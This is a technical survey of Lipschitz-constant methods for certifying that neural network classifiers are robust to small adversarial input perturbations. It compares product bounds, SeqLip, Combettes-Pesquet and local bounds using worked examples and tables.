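# Lipschitz certification of neural networks: methods, tightness and cost

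## How a Lipschitz bound gives a certified radius

Lipschitz certification proves that a neural network's prediction stays the same when its input changes a little. It uses the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. A single division combines this constant with the winning class's lead over the others to give a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. The constant is hard to find. Nearly every trained network has one, but its value is unknown, so most research in this field looks for upper bounds that are not too far above it.

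Such proofs are needed because of adversarial perturbations. These are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses so that a classifier gets the input wrong. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the study of these perturbations to two groups. Biggio and colleagues treated the evasion of classifiers as a security problem, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. Szegedy's group also offered a first explanation in terms of Lipschitz constants. Their bounds on how much each layer could amplify a change were very large, so two images that look alike could receive very different scores.

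Better attacks broke many of the defences that followed. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) recall in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that, soon after ICLR 2018 announced its accepted papers, Athalye and colleagues reported that many of the defences in them were inadequate. A certificate, by contrast, covers every perturbation up to a stated size, including those that no attacker has tried.

### Measuring a perturbation

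An input x is a list of d numbers, so a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which is another list of the same length, to x. The literature mostly uses two norms to measure the size of δ. The Euclidean norm, or ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of a perturbation can differ considerably. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of a 28-by-28 image gives a perturbation of ℓ∞ norm 0.1 and ℓ2 norm 0.1 × 28 = 2.8, while changing one pixel by 1 gives a perturbation of norm 1 in both. The ℓ2 norm always lies between the ℓ∞ norm and √d times the ℓ∞ norm, where d is the input dimension. A guarantee for all perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to r therefore also covers all perturbations of ℓ∞ norm up to r/√d, but this radius is much smaller when d is large. Tsuzuku and his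 co-authors, for example, divide an ℓ2 radius of 1.02 by 28 to get an ℓ∞ radius of 0.036.

Every norm on perturbations comes with a dual norm, which is the right yardstick for gradients. Take a linear score, the sum of v_i x_i over all pixels, and let an attacker change each pixel by at most t. The attacker does best by moving every pixel by the full t in the direction of its weight's sign, and the score then moves by t times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is the ℓ1 norm of v, so ℓ1 is the dual of ℓ∞. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. For the whole family of ℓp norms, the dual of ℓp is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and Hölder's inequality states the general rule:

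|⟨v, δ⟩| ≤ ‖v‖_q ‖δ‖_p

Here ⟨v, δ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. For each v some δ makes the two sides equal.

### The margin and the Lipschitz constant

A classifier with K classes computes scores f_1(x), …, f_K(x) and predicts the class c with the highest score. The margin M(x) is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. Many networks end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities without changing their order, so one can leave it out and work with the raw scores.

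The Lipschitz constant of a function h is the smallest number L for which

‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the norms used to measure its inputs and outputs, so a constant reported without those norms means little. For a linear map under Euclidean norms, the constant is the largest singular value of the map's matrix, known as the spectral norm.

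When h returns a single number, its Lipschitz constant L equals the largest value of the gradient's dual norm, ‖∇h‖_q, over the region in question. To see why, suppose h is differentiable and consider the straight line from x to y. The total change in h is the average of ⟨∇h, y − x⟩ along this line, and by Hölder's inequality ⟨∇h, y − x⟩ is at most ‖∇h‖_q ‖y − x‖_p at each point. So L cannot exceed the largest gradient norm. L cannot be smaller either, because a very short step from any point, in the direction that makes Hölder's inequality an equality, changes h at the rate ‖∇h‖_q. The line from x to y has to stay inside the region, which is why *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states the equality for convex regions, such as the whole input space or any ball.

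Most networks of practical interest are not differentiable everywhere because they use the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) extended the differentiable argument to ReLU networks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. A straight line through the input space of a ReLU network crosses only finitely many kinks, so one can apply the argument to each piece between two kinks, using one-sided slopes in place of the gradient, and add up the results. Luo and her co-authors reach the same result with Clarke's generalised gradient, which at a kink contains every limit of nearby gradients and all the averages of those limits.

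### Two formulas for the radius

Suppose the network predicts class c at x, and let j be some other class. The difference g_j = f_c − f_j is positive at x, and class j can overtake only where g_j falls to zero. Write L_j for the Lipschitz constant of g_j. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave this quantity its name, the cross-Lipschitz constant. By the definition of a Lipschitz constant,

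g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − L_j ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below g_j(x)/L_j, so within that distance class j cannot win. Taking the smallest such distance over all rival classes gives the pairwise formula:

r = min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j

This r is a certified radius, a proven lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Weng and colleagues give this short proof and illustrate it geometrically. The graph of g_j has to stay between the two lines through (x, g_j(x)) with slopes L_j and −L_j, so the nearest place where it could touch zero is g_j(x)/L_j away. The two scores may tie at exactly that distance, so it is safest to read the guarantee as covering perturbations strictly smaller than r. Hein and Andriushchenko had proved a version for differentiable classifiers a year earlier, by integrating gradients and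 then maximising over the size of a ball around the input.

A class other than the runner-up can set the certified radius. Suppose class 2 scores 2 points below the winner and class 3 scores 3 points below, with cross-Lipschitz constants of 4 and 10 respectively. A perturbation must have size at least 2/4 = 0.5 to bring class 2 level with the winner, but one of size 3/10 = 0.3 might be enough for class 3, so the radius is 0.3.

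A cheaper formula uses a single constant L for the whole vector of scores, with Euclidean norms on both sides. A perturbation δ then moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖. For a rival j, the worst case is that all of this movement goes into two scores, with the winner's score dropping by a and the rival's rising by b, where a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The sum a + b is largest when the two are equal, and it then comes to √2 L‖δ‖. No gap can shrink by more than that, and the smallest gap is the margin, so the prediction holds for every perturbation smaller than

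r = M(x) / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues prove this whole-vector formula in full. For other norms, only the factor changes. Luo and colleagues derive a factor of 2^(1−1/p) when the ℓp norm measures both inputs and scores, which is √2 for the Euclidean norm and 2 for ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ factor is 2 because a limit on the largest change in any one score lets the winning score fall by that limit while the rival score rises by the same amount.

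With exact Lipschitz constants, the pairwise formula never gives a smaller Euclidean radius than the whole-vector formula. The difference f_c − f_j is the inner product of the score vector with a vector of length √2, which has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, so L_j is at most √2 L. Each numerator f_c(x) − f_j(x) is also at least as large as the margin.

The pairwise formula's advantage over the whole-vector formula depends on whether the scores move in opposite directions or together. For a single input x with scores x and −x, the vector has constant √2 and the difference 2x has constant 2, so the two formulas agree. Now suppose the scores are 11x and 10x. At x = 2 the gap is 2 and the difference, x, has constant 1, so the pairwise formula gives a radius of 2, which is exact. The whole vector has constant √221, about 14.9, and its formula gives a radius of only 0.095, because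 nearly all of the movement is common to both scores and doesn't affect which is larger.

In practice one has only upper bounds on these constants, and a poor bound on L_j could exceed √2 times a good bound on L. But √2 times any bound on L is also a valid bound on L_j, so one can use whichever is smaller. The main drawback of the pairwise formula is that it needs a constant for every pair of classes, which means 45 constants for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand.

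Most networks allow a compromise because their last layer is linear, with a row of weights w_j for each class j. L_j is then at most L_sub ‖w_c − w_j‖₂, where L_sub is the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer. Only L_sub is difficult to bound, and the same bound works for every class. The other factor is just the norm of the difference between two rows. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version in their experiments.

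For a linear classifier, the gradient of f_c − f_j is w_c − w_j everywhere, so the pairwise formula does not need a bound on it. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that the radius then equals the true distance to the nearest change of class. For real networks, the radius falls short of that distance because the gradient varies with the input.

The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both by 10, so the radius doesn't change. A network can therefore have a large margin at x and still change its answer a short distance away.

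### Global constants, local constants and estimates

Both formulas work with either a global Lipschitz constant, which holds over the whole input space, or a local one, which holds only in a stated region, usually a ball around x. The local constant is never larger than the global one. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that the difference matters most for ideal robust classifiers, which are almost flat over large regions and change sharply between them. The global constant of such a classifier reflects only the sharp changes.

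Suppose the score difference is 1 at the input, falls with slope 0.1 out to a distance of 5, and then drops with slope 100. It reaches zero at a distance of 5.005. The global constant is 100 and certifies a radius of 0.01. The local constant on the ball of radius 5 is 0.1, and the division gives 10, which is plainly too much. The local constant holds only inside the ball, so the certificate has to stop at the ball's edge:

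r = min(R, gap / local constant)

Here R is the radius of the ball, and the certified radius is 5, almost the true distance. A larger ball raises the cap on the certified radius but may include regions where the function is steeper, so choosing R is a small optimisation problem.

A separate question is whether the number in the denominator is a proven bound. A sound bound is a computed value that provably never falls below the true Lipschitz constant, and dividing it by the true constant gives its overestimation factor, which is 1 for an exact result. An overestimation factor of 10 makes the certified radius ten times smaller than it need be, but the radius is still valid. Tsuzuku and colleagues set out the losses as a chain, in which each quantity is at most as large as the next:

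margin / computed bound ≤ margin / global constant ≤ margin / local constant ≤ smallest class-changing perturbation

Strictly, the local constant must hold on a ball that contains that perturbation, and the margin must be divided by √2 if the constants are for the whole score vector. The loss on the left comes from the method of computation, and the loss in the middle comes from steep regions far from the input. The loss on the right arises because, even near the input, the function seldom falls at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary.

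Unlike an upper bound, an estimate of the Lipschitz constant can make the radius too large. The usual estimate is the largest gradient norm over many sampled points. It never exceeds the true constant, but it falls below it if the sample misses the steepest point, and the resulting radius is then too large to certify anything. Weng and colleagues estimated local constants from sampled gradients and compared the resulting radii with adversarial examples. On the image network Inception-v3, for one attack targeting the least likely class, 25% of the images had a known adversarial example inside the estimated ℓ2 radius, which is impossible for a certified radius.

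### Stable predictions and correct ones

A certificate proves that the prediction does not change near x, but not that the prediction is correct. If a network is wrong at x and has a large certified radius there, it is provably wrong throughout the ball. Brau and colleagues stress this point and also distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A network may resist every attack even though there is no way to prove it, and a linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have tiny radii.

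A classifier that always gives the same answer can have a Lipschitz constant of zero and an infinite certified radius, but on ten equally common classes it is right one time in ten. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least a stated size. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and 60 images have a certified radius of at least 0.5, but the network misclassifies 3 of those 60. Its certified robust accuracy at 0.5 is 57%. The true share of images that the network classifies both correctly and robustly at 0.5 may be higher, because an image's distance to the decision boundary can exceed 0.5 even when its certified radius does not.

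Tsuzuku and colleagues define the margin as the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, whereas the definition above starts from the predicted class's score. Their margin is negative when the network misclassifies an input, so that input has no certified radius.

### Two one-input networks

Two networks small enough to work out by hand let us compare methods against a known answer. Both have one input x and a hidden layer of two neurons, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). One network outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the other outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

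| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output g(x) | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the absolute value of x | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is x |
| The class changes when | g rises to 5 | g falls to 1 |
| Input | x = 1 | x = 3 |
| Margin | 5 − 1 = 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| True Lipschitz constant | 1 | 1 |
| True distance to the change of class | 4, at x = 5 | 2, at x = 1 |

The output g is the difference between two class scores, up to a fixed threshold and a sign. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore already a cross-Lipschitz constant, and the certified radius is the margin divided by that constant, with no factor of √2.

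For any x other than zero, exactly one of the two neurons is on, meaning that its input is positive. Network A has slope 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left. Network B has slope 1 throughout, because the kinks of its two neurons cancel. The local and global Lipschitz constants are therefore 1 in both networks, and an exact method certifies the full distances of 4 and 2. If a method certifies less on these networks, it does so only because it overestimates the constant. For example, a sound bound of 2 on the constant would reduce the radii to 2 and 1.

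Network A also shows how a certificate and an attack fit together. Suppose an attacker searches only to the left of x = 1. The class changes at x = −5, so the attack succeeds with a perturbation of size 6. This is an attack distance, the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation that an attack has found, and it is an upper bound on the true minimum because a better search might find something closer. Put it beside the certificate from the bound of 2:

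certified radius 2 ≤ true smallest perturbation 4 ≤ attack distance 6

The attack distance is three times the certified radius, but one cannot tell from that ratio alone how much of the gap is due to a loose bound and how much to a weak attack. Here the true value is known to be 4, so the loose bound accounts for a factor of 2 and the weak attack for a factor of 1.5. For a ReLU network of useful size, one normally has only the certified radius and the attack distance, because deciding exactly whether a prediction holds throughout a ball is NP-complete.

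## Multiplying the norms of the layers

The product bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013), a paper on adversarial examples, introduced it. The bound takes very little computation, but it is often far too large for deep networks.

The proof needs only the definition of a Lipschitz constant. If f has constant L_f and g has constant L_g, then

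‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖x − y‖,

so applying f and then g has a constant of at most L_g L_f. A plain network is a long chain of such steps. It multiplies the input by a weight matrix W_1, adds a vector of biases, applies ReLU to every entry, multiplies by W_2, and so on up to the last matrix W_m. Adding a bias shifts both points equally and leaves their difference alone. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. That leaves the matrices, and in the Euclidean norm the constant of each matrix is its spectral norm ‖W_k‖. The product bound is therefore

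L ≤ ‖W_m‖ ⋯ ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖.

In networks A and B, the first weight matrix is the column (1, −1), with norm √2. The second is the row (1, 1) in A and (1, −1) in B, each with norm √2. The product bound is 2 for both networks, although the true constant is 1. The certified radii are therefore 2 and 1, half the true distances.

Other activation functions have their own constants. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) lists the sigmoid among those with constant 1, but Luo and colleagues show that its constant is 1/4. Using 1 still gives a sound bound, but with three sigmoid layers that bound is 64 times larger than the one obtained with 1/4.

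### Computing the norms

The power method is the usual way to estimate the spectral norm of a dense layer's weight matrix W. It starts from a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by WᵀW, rescaling it to length 1 each time. Each multiplication turns v towards the direction that W stretches most, so ‖Wv‖ approaches the spectral norm from below. A strict certificate therefore needs an allowance for the remaining error.

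A convolutional layer is also a linear map, but its matrix can be very large. A layer that slides 3-by-3 filters over a 28-by-28 grid, with 32 channels in and 64 out, has 18,432 weights, but its matrix has about 1.26 billion entries. Szegedy and colleagues avoid the large matrix with a Fourier transform, which splits the convolution into one small matrix per frequency. The norm of the layer is the largest spectral norm of these matrices. Scaman and Virmaux instead run the power method without writing out any matrix. They note that WᵀWv is the gradient, at v, of half the squared length of Wv, and deep-learning software computes such gradients automatically. Each step takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the layer.

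Szegedy and colleagues computed the norms for AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional and three dense layers. The norms range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and their product is about 793,000, not counting the normalisation layers. With that constant, an image with a margin of 10 would have a certified radius of about 0.000009. They warn that a small bound rules out adversarial examples but a large one does not prove that they exist. They also give max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, a constant of 1. This is correct when the windows do not overlap, but when they do, one pixel can change several outputs at once.

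Scaman and Virmaux's algorithm AutoLip extends the product bound to any function that software can differentiate automatically, including the many networks that branch and rejoin. It goes through the operations in order. For each operation, it multiplies each input's bound by the largest possible norm of the operation's derivative with respect to that input, then adds the products. A residual block, which computes x + h(x), gets a bound of 1 plus the bound for h. On a plain chain with 1-Lipschitz activations, AutoLip returns exactly the product bound.

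### Why the product is too large

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that the product bound is exact for one linear map followed by an activation, for almost every square weight matrix. The bound can be loose once a second linear map follows the activation.

The product bound is loose partly because layers seldom stretch the same direction most. Suppose W_1 multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, and W_2 does the reverse. Each has norm 10, so the product bound is 100, but no input direction gets both stretches, and the true constant is 10. The bound is exact only if the output that one layer stretches most, after passing through the activation, points in the direction the next layer stretches most.

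Scaman and Virmaux calculate how much the alignment between layers could matter in an idealised network, where each matrix has one dominant singular value and the dominant directions of successive layers are random. Two random directions in a wide layer are almost perpendicular. A ReLU layer can bring them closer by switching some coordinates off, but even the best choice preserves only 1/π of the stretch. Accounting for alignment would therefore reduce the product bound by a factor of π for each activation layer, or about 97 in total for five weight matrices. They regard this as the largest improvement one could hope for, because the layers of a trained network are not independent and their other singular values are not negligible.

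Neurons that are never on also inflate the product. In an example from Kuang and colleagues, one neuron computes y = ReLU(1000x) and the next computes z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, the second neuron never gets a positive input, and z is always 0. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the product bound is a million.

Biases can determine whether neurons are on together. If both hidden neurons of network B have a bias of 1, the output is ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x). Both neurons are then on for every x between −1 and 1, where the slope is 2, so the product bound is exact. With biases of 0 or −1, the two neurons are never on together and the constant is 1. The weights are the same in all these cases, so any sound method that uses only the weights must return at least 2 for network B. Such a method could return 1 for network A, whose constant is 1 whatever the biases, because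 its two neurons contribute opposite slopes that cancel when both are on.

Kuang and colleagues build larger examples of the same kind, using d neurons whose weights alternate in sign. The product bound for these networks is d. If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel and the Lipschitz constant is 0, but if the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the constant is d/2.

Badly scaled weights can make the bound arbitrarily large. For any λ > 0, ReLU(λz) = λ ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ doesn't change the function. Applying this to the first neuron of network A with λ = 10 turns the matrices into the column (10, −1) and the row (0.1, 1). The product of their norms is 10.1, although the network still computes |x|. For general λ, the product is λ + 1/λ, which is smallest at λ = 1, so rescaling cannot bring the bound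 for A or B below 2.

### SeqLip

At almost every input x, the derivative of a ReLU network is the matrix

W_m D_{m−1} ⋯ W_2 D_1 W_1,

where each D_k is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron in layer k that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. These ones and zeros make up the activation pattern at x. The true constant is the largest spectral norm of this matrix over all inputs. An easier quantity to describe is its largest spectral norm over all patterns, including those that no input produces. This can only be larger, so it is a sound bound.

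For network A, the matrix is the single number d_1 − d_2, where each d is 0 or 1. The maximum over patterns is therefore 1, which is exact. For network B, the matrix is d_1 + d_2, and the maximum is 2, which would need both neurons to be on.

Pintore and Després (2024) point out in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that trying every pattern takes time exponential in the total number of neurons. With 200 hidden neurons, there are about 10⁶⁰ patterns. SeqLip, the second algorithm of Scaman and Virmaux, reduces the time by choosing each layer's pattern separately.

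1. Factor each weight matrix by its singular value decomposition, W_k = U_k Σ_k V_kᵀ, into a rotation, a stretch along the coordinate axes and another rotation.
2. Split the stretch of every middle matrix into two equal parts, Σ_k = Σ_k^½ Σ_k^½, and give one part to the activation layer before it and the other to the activation layer after it. The first and last matrices have only one neighbour each, which gets the whole stretch.
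3. For each activation layer, find the on-off pattern that maximises the norm of everything now assigned to it.
4. Multiply these maxima.

SeqLip's bound never exceeds the product bound. Switching neurons off cannot raise a factor's norm above the product of the norms of the matrices on either side, and the square roots of the spectral norms multiply back to the full norms. With one hidden layer there is only one factor, so SeqLip equals the maximum over activation patterns, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. It certifies the full distance of 4 for A, but no more than the product bound does for B.

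Scaman and Virmaux tested SeqLip on small networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With only two inputs, a search over a fine grid finds a slope close to the true constant but never above it, so the ratios in the table slightly overstate how far the bounds exceed the true constant.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope on the grid | Product bound / slope | SeqLip / slope |
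|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 | 19 | 10 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 | 45 | 20 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 144 |

The true Lipschitz constant hardly grows with depth, while the SeqLip bound and the product of the layer norms both grow very fast. At ten layers, the SeqLip bound is almost 8 times smaller than the product, but still more than 100 times the true constant.

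Exact SeqLip has to try 2ⁿ patterns for a layer of n neurons, and Scaman and Virmaux do this only up to about 20 neurons. For wider layers they use Greedy SeqLip, which looks for the maximum in step 3 by gradient ascent. Gradient ascent can stop short of the maximum, which makes the computed value too low. On the ten-layer network it found 2,463.36, while the exact value is 2,463.44. This error is tiny, but it makes the result invalid as an upper bound, and its size can't be checked on layers too wide for the exact method. On the largest layers Greedy SeqLip also keeps only the 200 largest singular values, and dropping the rest can lower the result further. Greedy SeqLip reduced the figure for AlexNet from 36.2 million to 5.45 million (with different weights from those of Szegedy and colleagues), but the smaller number is an estimate and not a certified bound.

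### Combettes and Pesquet's bound

The product bound uses only the fact that the activation has Lipschitz constant 1. Syed and Hu (2025) explain in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the bound therefore holds for every 1-Lipschitz activation, including the worst case. If network A used the absolute value in place of ReLU, it would compute 2|x|, and the bound of 2 would be exact. But the slope of ReLU is never negative, and Combettes and Pesquet (2019) exploit this in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*.

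They write ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2, half of which is just the input and half a 1-Lipschitz function. Pintore and Després give a short proof based on the same split. Each matrix D_k equals (I + Z_k)/2, where I is the identity and Z_k is diagonal with entries of 1 and −1, so that its norm is 1. For three weight matrices, putting this into the derivative and multiplying out gives

W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 = ¼ (W_3 W_2 W_1 + W_3 Z_2 W_2 W_1 + W_3 W_2 Z_1 W_1 + W_3 Z_2 W_2 Z_1 W_1).

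The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, and each Z contributes at most 1. The constant of the network is therefore at most θ_3, the average of four numbers:

- ‖W_3 W_2 W_1‖, from the term that contains no Z;
- ‖W_3‖ ‖W_2 W_1‖, from the term that contains only Z_2;
- ‖W_3 W_2‖ ‖W_1‖, from the term that contains only Z_1;
- ‖W_3‖ ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖, from the term that contains both.

The last of these numbers is the product bound. The other three are never larger, and they are smaller wherever neighbouring matrices stretch different directions, because the norm of a product accounts for the mismatch. The average is therefore never larger than the product bound. It is also at most 4 times smaller, or 2^(m−1) times for m matrices, because the product bound is one of the numbers averaged.

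With two matrices, the formula is ½ (‖W_2 W_1‖ + ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖). For network A, W_2 W_1 = 1 − 1 = 0, and the bound is ½ (0 + 2) = 1, which is exact. For B, W_2 W_1 = 1 + 1 = 2, and the bound stays at 2. However, the formula is sensitive to bad scaling. On the version of A with λ = 10, it gives 5.05, while SeqLip still gives 1. Neither method lowers the bound of a million for the neuron that is never on, because both ignore which patterns can occur.

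The sum has 2^(m−1) terms, so writing it out becomes exponentially more expensive with depth. Ten matrices need 512 terms, and fifty need more than 500 trillion. The terms share most of their factors, though, and Combettes and Pesquet also give a recursion that reaches the same number. For ReLU it is

θ_m = ½ θ_{m−1} ‖W_m‖ + ¼ θ_{m−2} ‖W_m W_{m−1}‖ + ⋯ + 2^{−(m−1)} θ_1 ‖W_m ⋯ W_2‖ + 2^{−(m−1)} ‖W_m ⋯ W_1‖.

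It needs one norm for every run of consecutive matrices, which makes 55 norms for ten matrices and 1,275 for fifty.

Combettes and Pesquet tested their bound on 1,000 networks with random weights, each with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs. Their bound averaged 0.67 of the product bound, and the maximum over all patterns averaged 0.45. Because the networks were very small and untrained, these figures are weak evidence about trained classifiers. For networks whose weights are all non-negative, the norm of the plain matrix product, ‖W_m ⋯ W_1‖, is a much simpler sound bound. Switching a neuron on never lowers any entry of the derivative in these networks, so the pattern with every neuron on gives the largest norm.

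For ℓ∞ perturbations the norms are easier to compute, because the ℓ∞ norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. Pintore and Després show that the bound of Combettes and Pesquet also holds in this norm, and they add a simpler bound, which replaces every weight by its absolute value, multiplies the matrices and takes the norm of the result. This bound never exceeds the product of the separate norms. In the earlier example with two stretches of 10, it gives the exact value, 10, while the product of the norms gives 100. They also propose another bound that improves on Combettes and Pesquet's in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, and it was exact on one test network with a known constant.

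### Rescaling a trained network

If bad scaling can inflate the product bound, a better scaling should reduce it. Kuang and colleagues tried this on a ReLU network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs. They trained it on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum until it classified at least 97% of the test images correctly. They then gave each of the 200 hidden neurons its own positive scaling factor and used a standard optimiser to search for the factors that minimise the product of the three norms.

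| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

ECLipsE, the method they compare with, solves a series of small semidefinite programs, one layer at a time.

Unlike Greedy SeqLip, rescaling can be stopped early and still give a sound bound, because any choice of positive factors leaves the function unchanged. A poor search only leaves the bound larger than necessary.

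Kuang and colleagues conclude that optimal scaling achieves more than half of the improvement of the semidefinite method, ECLipsE, in about a tenth of the time. This is correct for the bound itself, which scaling lowers by 4.84 and ECLipsE by 8.90. But certified radii depend on the reciprocal of the bound, so scaling's share of their improvement is a little smaller. It lengthens every radius by 22%, compared with 50% for ECLipsE.

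This one network shows that the plain product bound can be at least 1.5 times too large on a trained classifier, and that scaling alone can cause a good part of the excess. Kuang and colleagues do not report the true constant, so we cannot tell how close 17.88 is to it. We also cannot tell what share of the excess scaling causes in other networks. Kuang and colleagues add, without giving figures, that the gap between the rescaled product and the semidefinite bounds almost disappears in some other cases, such as when the network is trained with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. The times also depend on the software and the accuracy required. With only two hidden layers, the network is too shallow to test whether errors multiply with depth as they do in Scaman and Virmaux's table.

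## Hein and Andriushchenko's local bound

All the bounds in the previous section depend only on the weights, so they give the same constant at every input. For network B that constant is at least 2, because it must allow for both hidden neurons being on together. At x = 3, though, the second neuron stays off until the input has moved by 3, and the class changes after a move of only 2. Hein and Andriushchenko's bound uses this kind of information because it covers only a ball around the input, and many neurons cannot switch on or off inside a small ball.

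Hein and Andriushchenko present their result as the first formal guarantee for individual inputs. Peck, Roels and colleagues also derived lower bounds on the size of adversarial perturbations in *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2017), presented at the same conference.

### The theorem and its proof

Let c be the predicted class at x, and suppose that every score has a gradient everywhere and that these gradients change without jumps. Perturbations have ℓp norms and gradients have the dual ℓq norm. For a ball of radius R around x, write

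L_j(R) = max over y in the ball of ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖_q.

This is the local cross-Lipschitz constant for class j. Theorem 2.1 of the 2017 paper states that no perturbation smaller than r changes the prediction, where

r = max over R > 0 of min( R, min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j(R) ).

The proof starts from a perturbation δ that succeeds, meaning that class j has caught up with class c at x + δ. Integrating the gradient along the straight line from x to x + δ gives the total change in the gap between the two scores:

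f_c(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) + ∫₀¹ ⟨∇f_c(x + tδ) − ∇f_j(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt.

The left-hand side is zero or negative, so the integral must cancel the whole of the original gap. By Hölder's inequality, the inner product at each point of the line is at least −‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖_q ‖δ‖_p. Therefore

f_c(x) − f_j(x) ≤ ‖δ‖_p ∫₀¹ ‖∇f_c(x + tδ) − ∇f_j(x + tδ)‖_q dt.

The integral on the right is the average gradient norm along the line, so the length of δ must be at least the gap divided by this average.

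The average depends on the unknown δ, so Hein and Andriushchenko replace the average with L_j(R), the largest gradient norm in the ball. This is valid for every line that stays inside the ball, but not necessarily for a δ longer than R. A successful δ is therefore either longer than R or has length at least (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j(R). In both cases its length is at least the smaller of the two numbers, which is why the bound is capped at R. The argument works for any R, so one can choose the R that gives the largest certified radius.

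Finding the best R is easy once L_j(R) is available. As R grows, the cap rises and the quotient can only fall. The best R is where the two meet, and Hein and Andriushchenko find it by binary search. (Their text says that the bound on the constant decreases with R. It increases, and the quotient decreases, which is all that the search needs.)

The score gap g(x) = 1 − x² illustrates the trade-off. At x = 0 the gap is 1, and the class changes at a distance of 1. The steepest slope on the ball of radius R is 2R, so the theorem certifies the smaller of R and 1/(2R). This is largest when the two are equal, at R = 1/√2, which gives a certified radius of about 0.71. Computing the constant more accurately would not help, since 2R is exact. The radius falls short of 1 because the proof uses the steepest slope in the ball instead of the average slope on the way to the boundary, which is 1. A global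 constant would give a certified radius of zero, since the slope of x² grows without limit.

If the attacker has to produce a valid image, one can also restrict the maximum to points of the ball whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The line segment from x to any such point consists of valid images too, so the proof still holds.

### The case for a local constant

Earlier proposals had concentrated on the global Lipschitz constant of each score. If every score has a small constant then so does every difference, because

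‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖_q ≤ ‖∇f_c(y)‖_q + ‖∇f_j(y)‖_q.

Hein and Andriushchenko point out that the converse fails, as it does for the scores 11x and 10x. Their separate objection to *global* constants depends on their view that the ideal robust classifier is almost flat within each class.

However, a score with a very different shape can give the same predictions. Brau and colleagues discuss signed distance classifiers, whose score is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The gradient of that score has norm 1 almost everywhere, so its global Lipschitz constant is 1, and dividing the score's absolute value by that constant gives the exact distance to the boundary. So although global constants are a poor choice for networks trained without regard to them, they can still be useful for networks designed around them.

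### The bound for one hidden layer

The theorem does not give a way to compute L_j(R), which is hard because L_j(R) is the maximum of a complicated function over a ball. Proposition 2.2 of the paper gives a sound bound on it for networks with one hidden layer, using Euclidean norms.

The score of class j in such a network is

f_j(x) = Σ_i w_ji σ(⟨u_i, x⟩),

where u_i holds the incoming weights of neuron i and w_ji is the weight from that neuron to class j. Hein and Andriushchenko leave out the biases, which are easy to put back. For the activation σ they use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU:

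σ(z) = (1/α) log(1 + e^(αz)), with slope σ′(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αz)).

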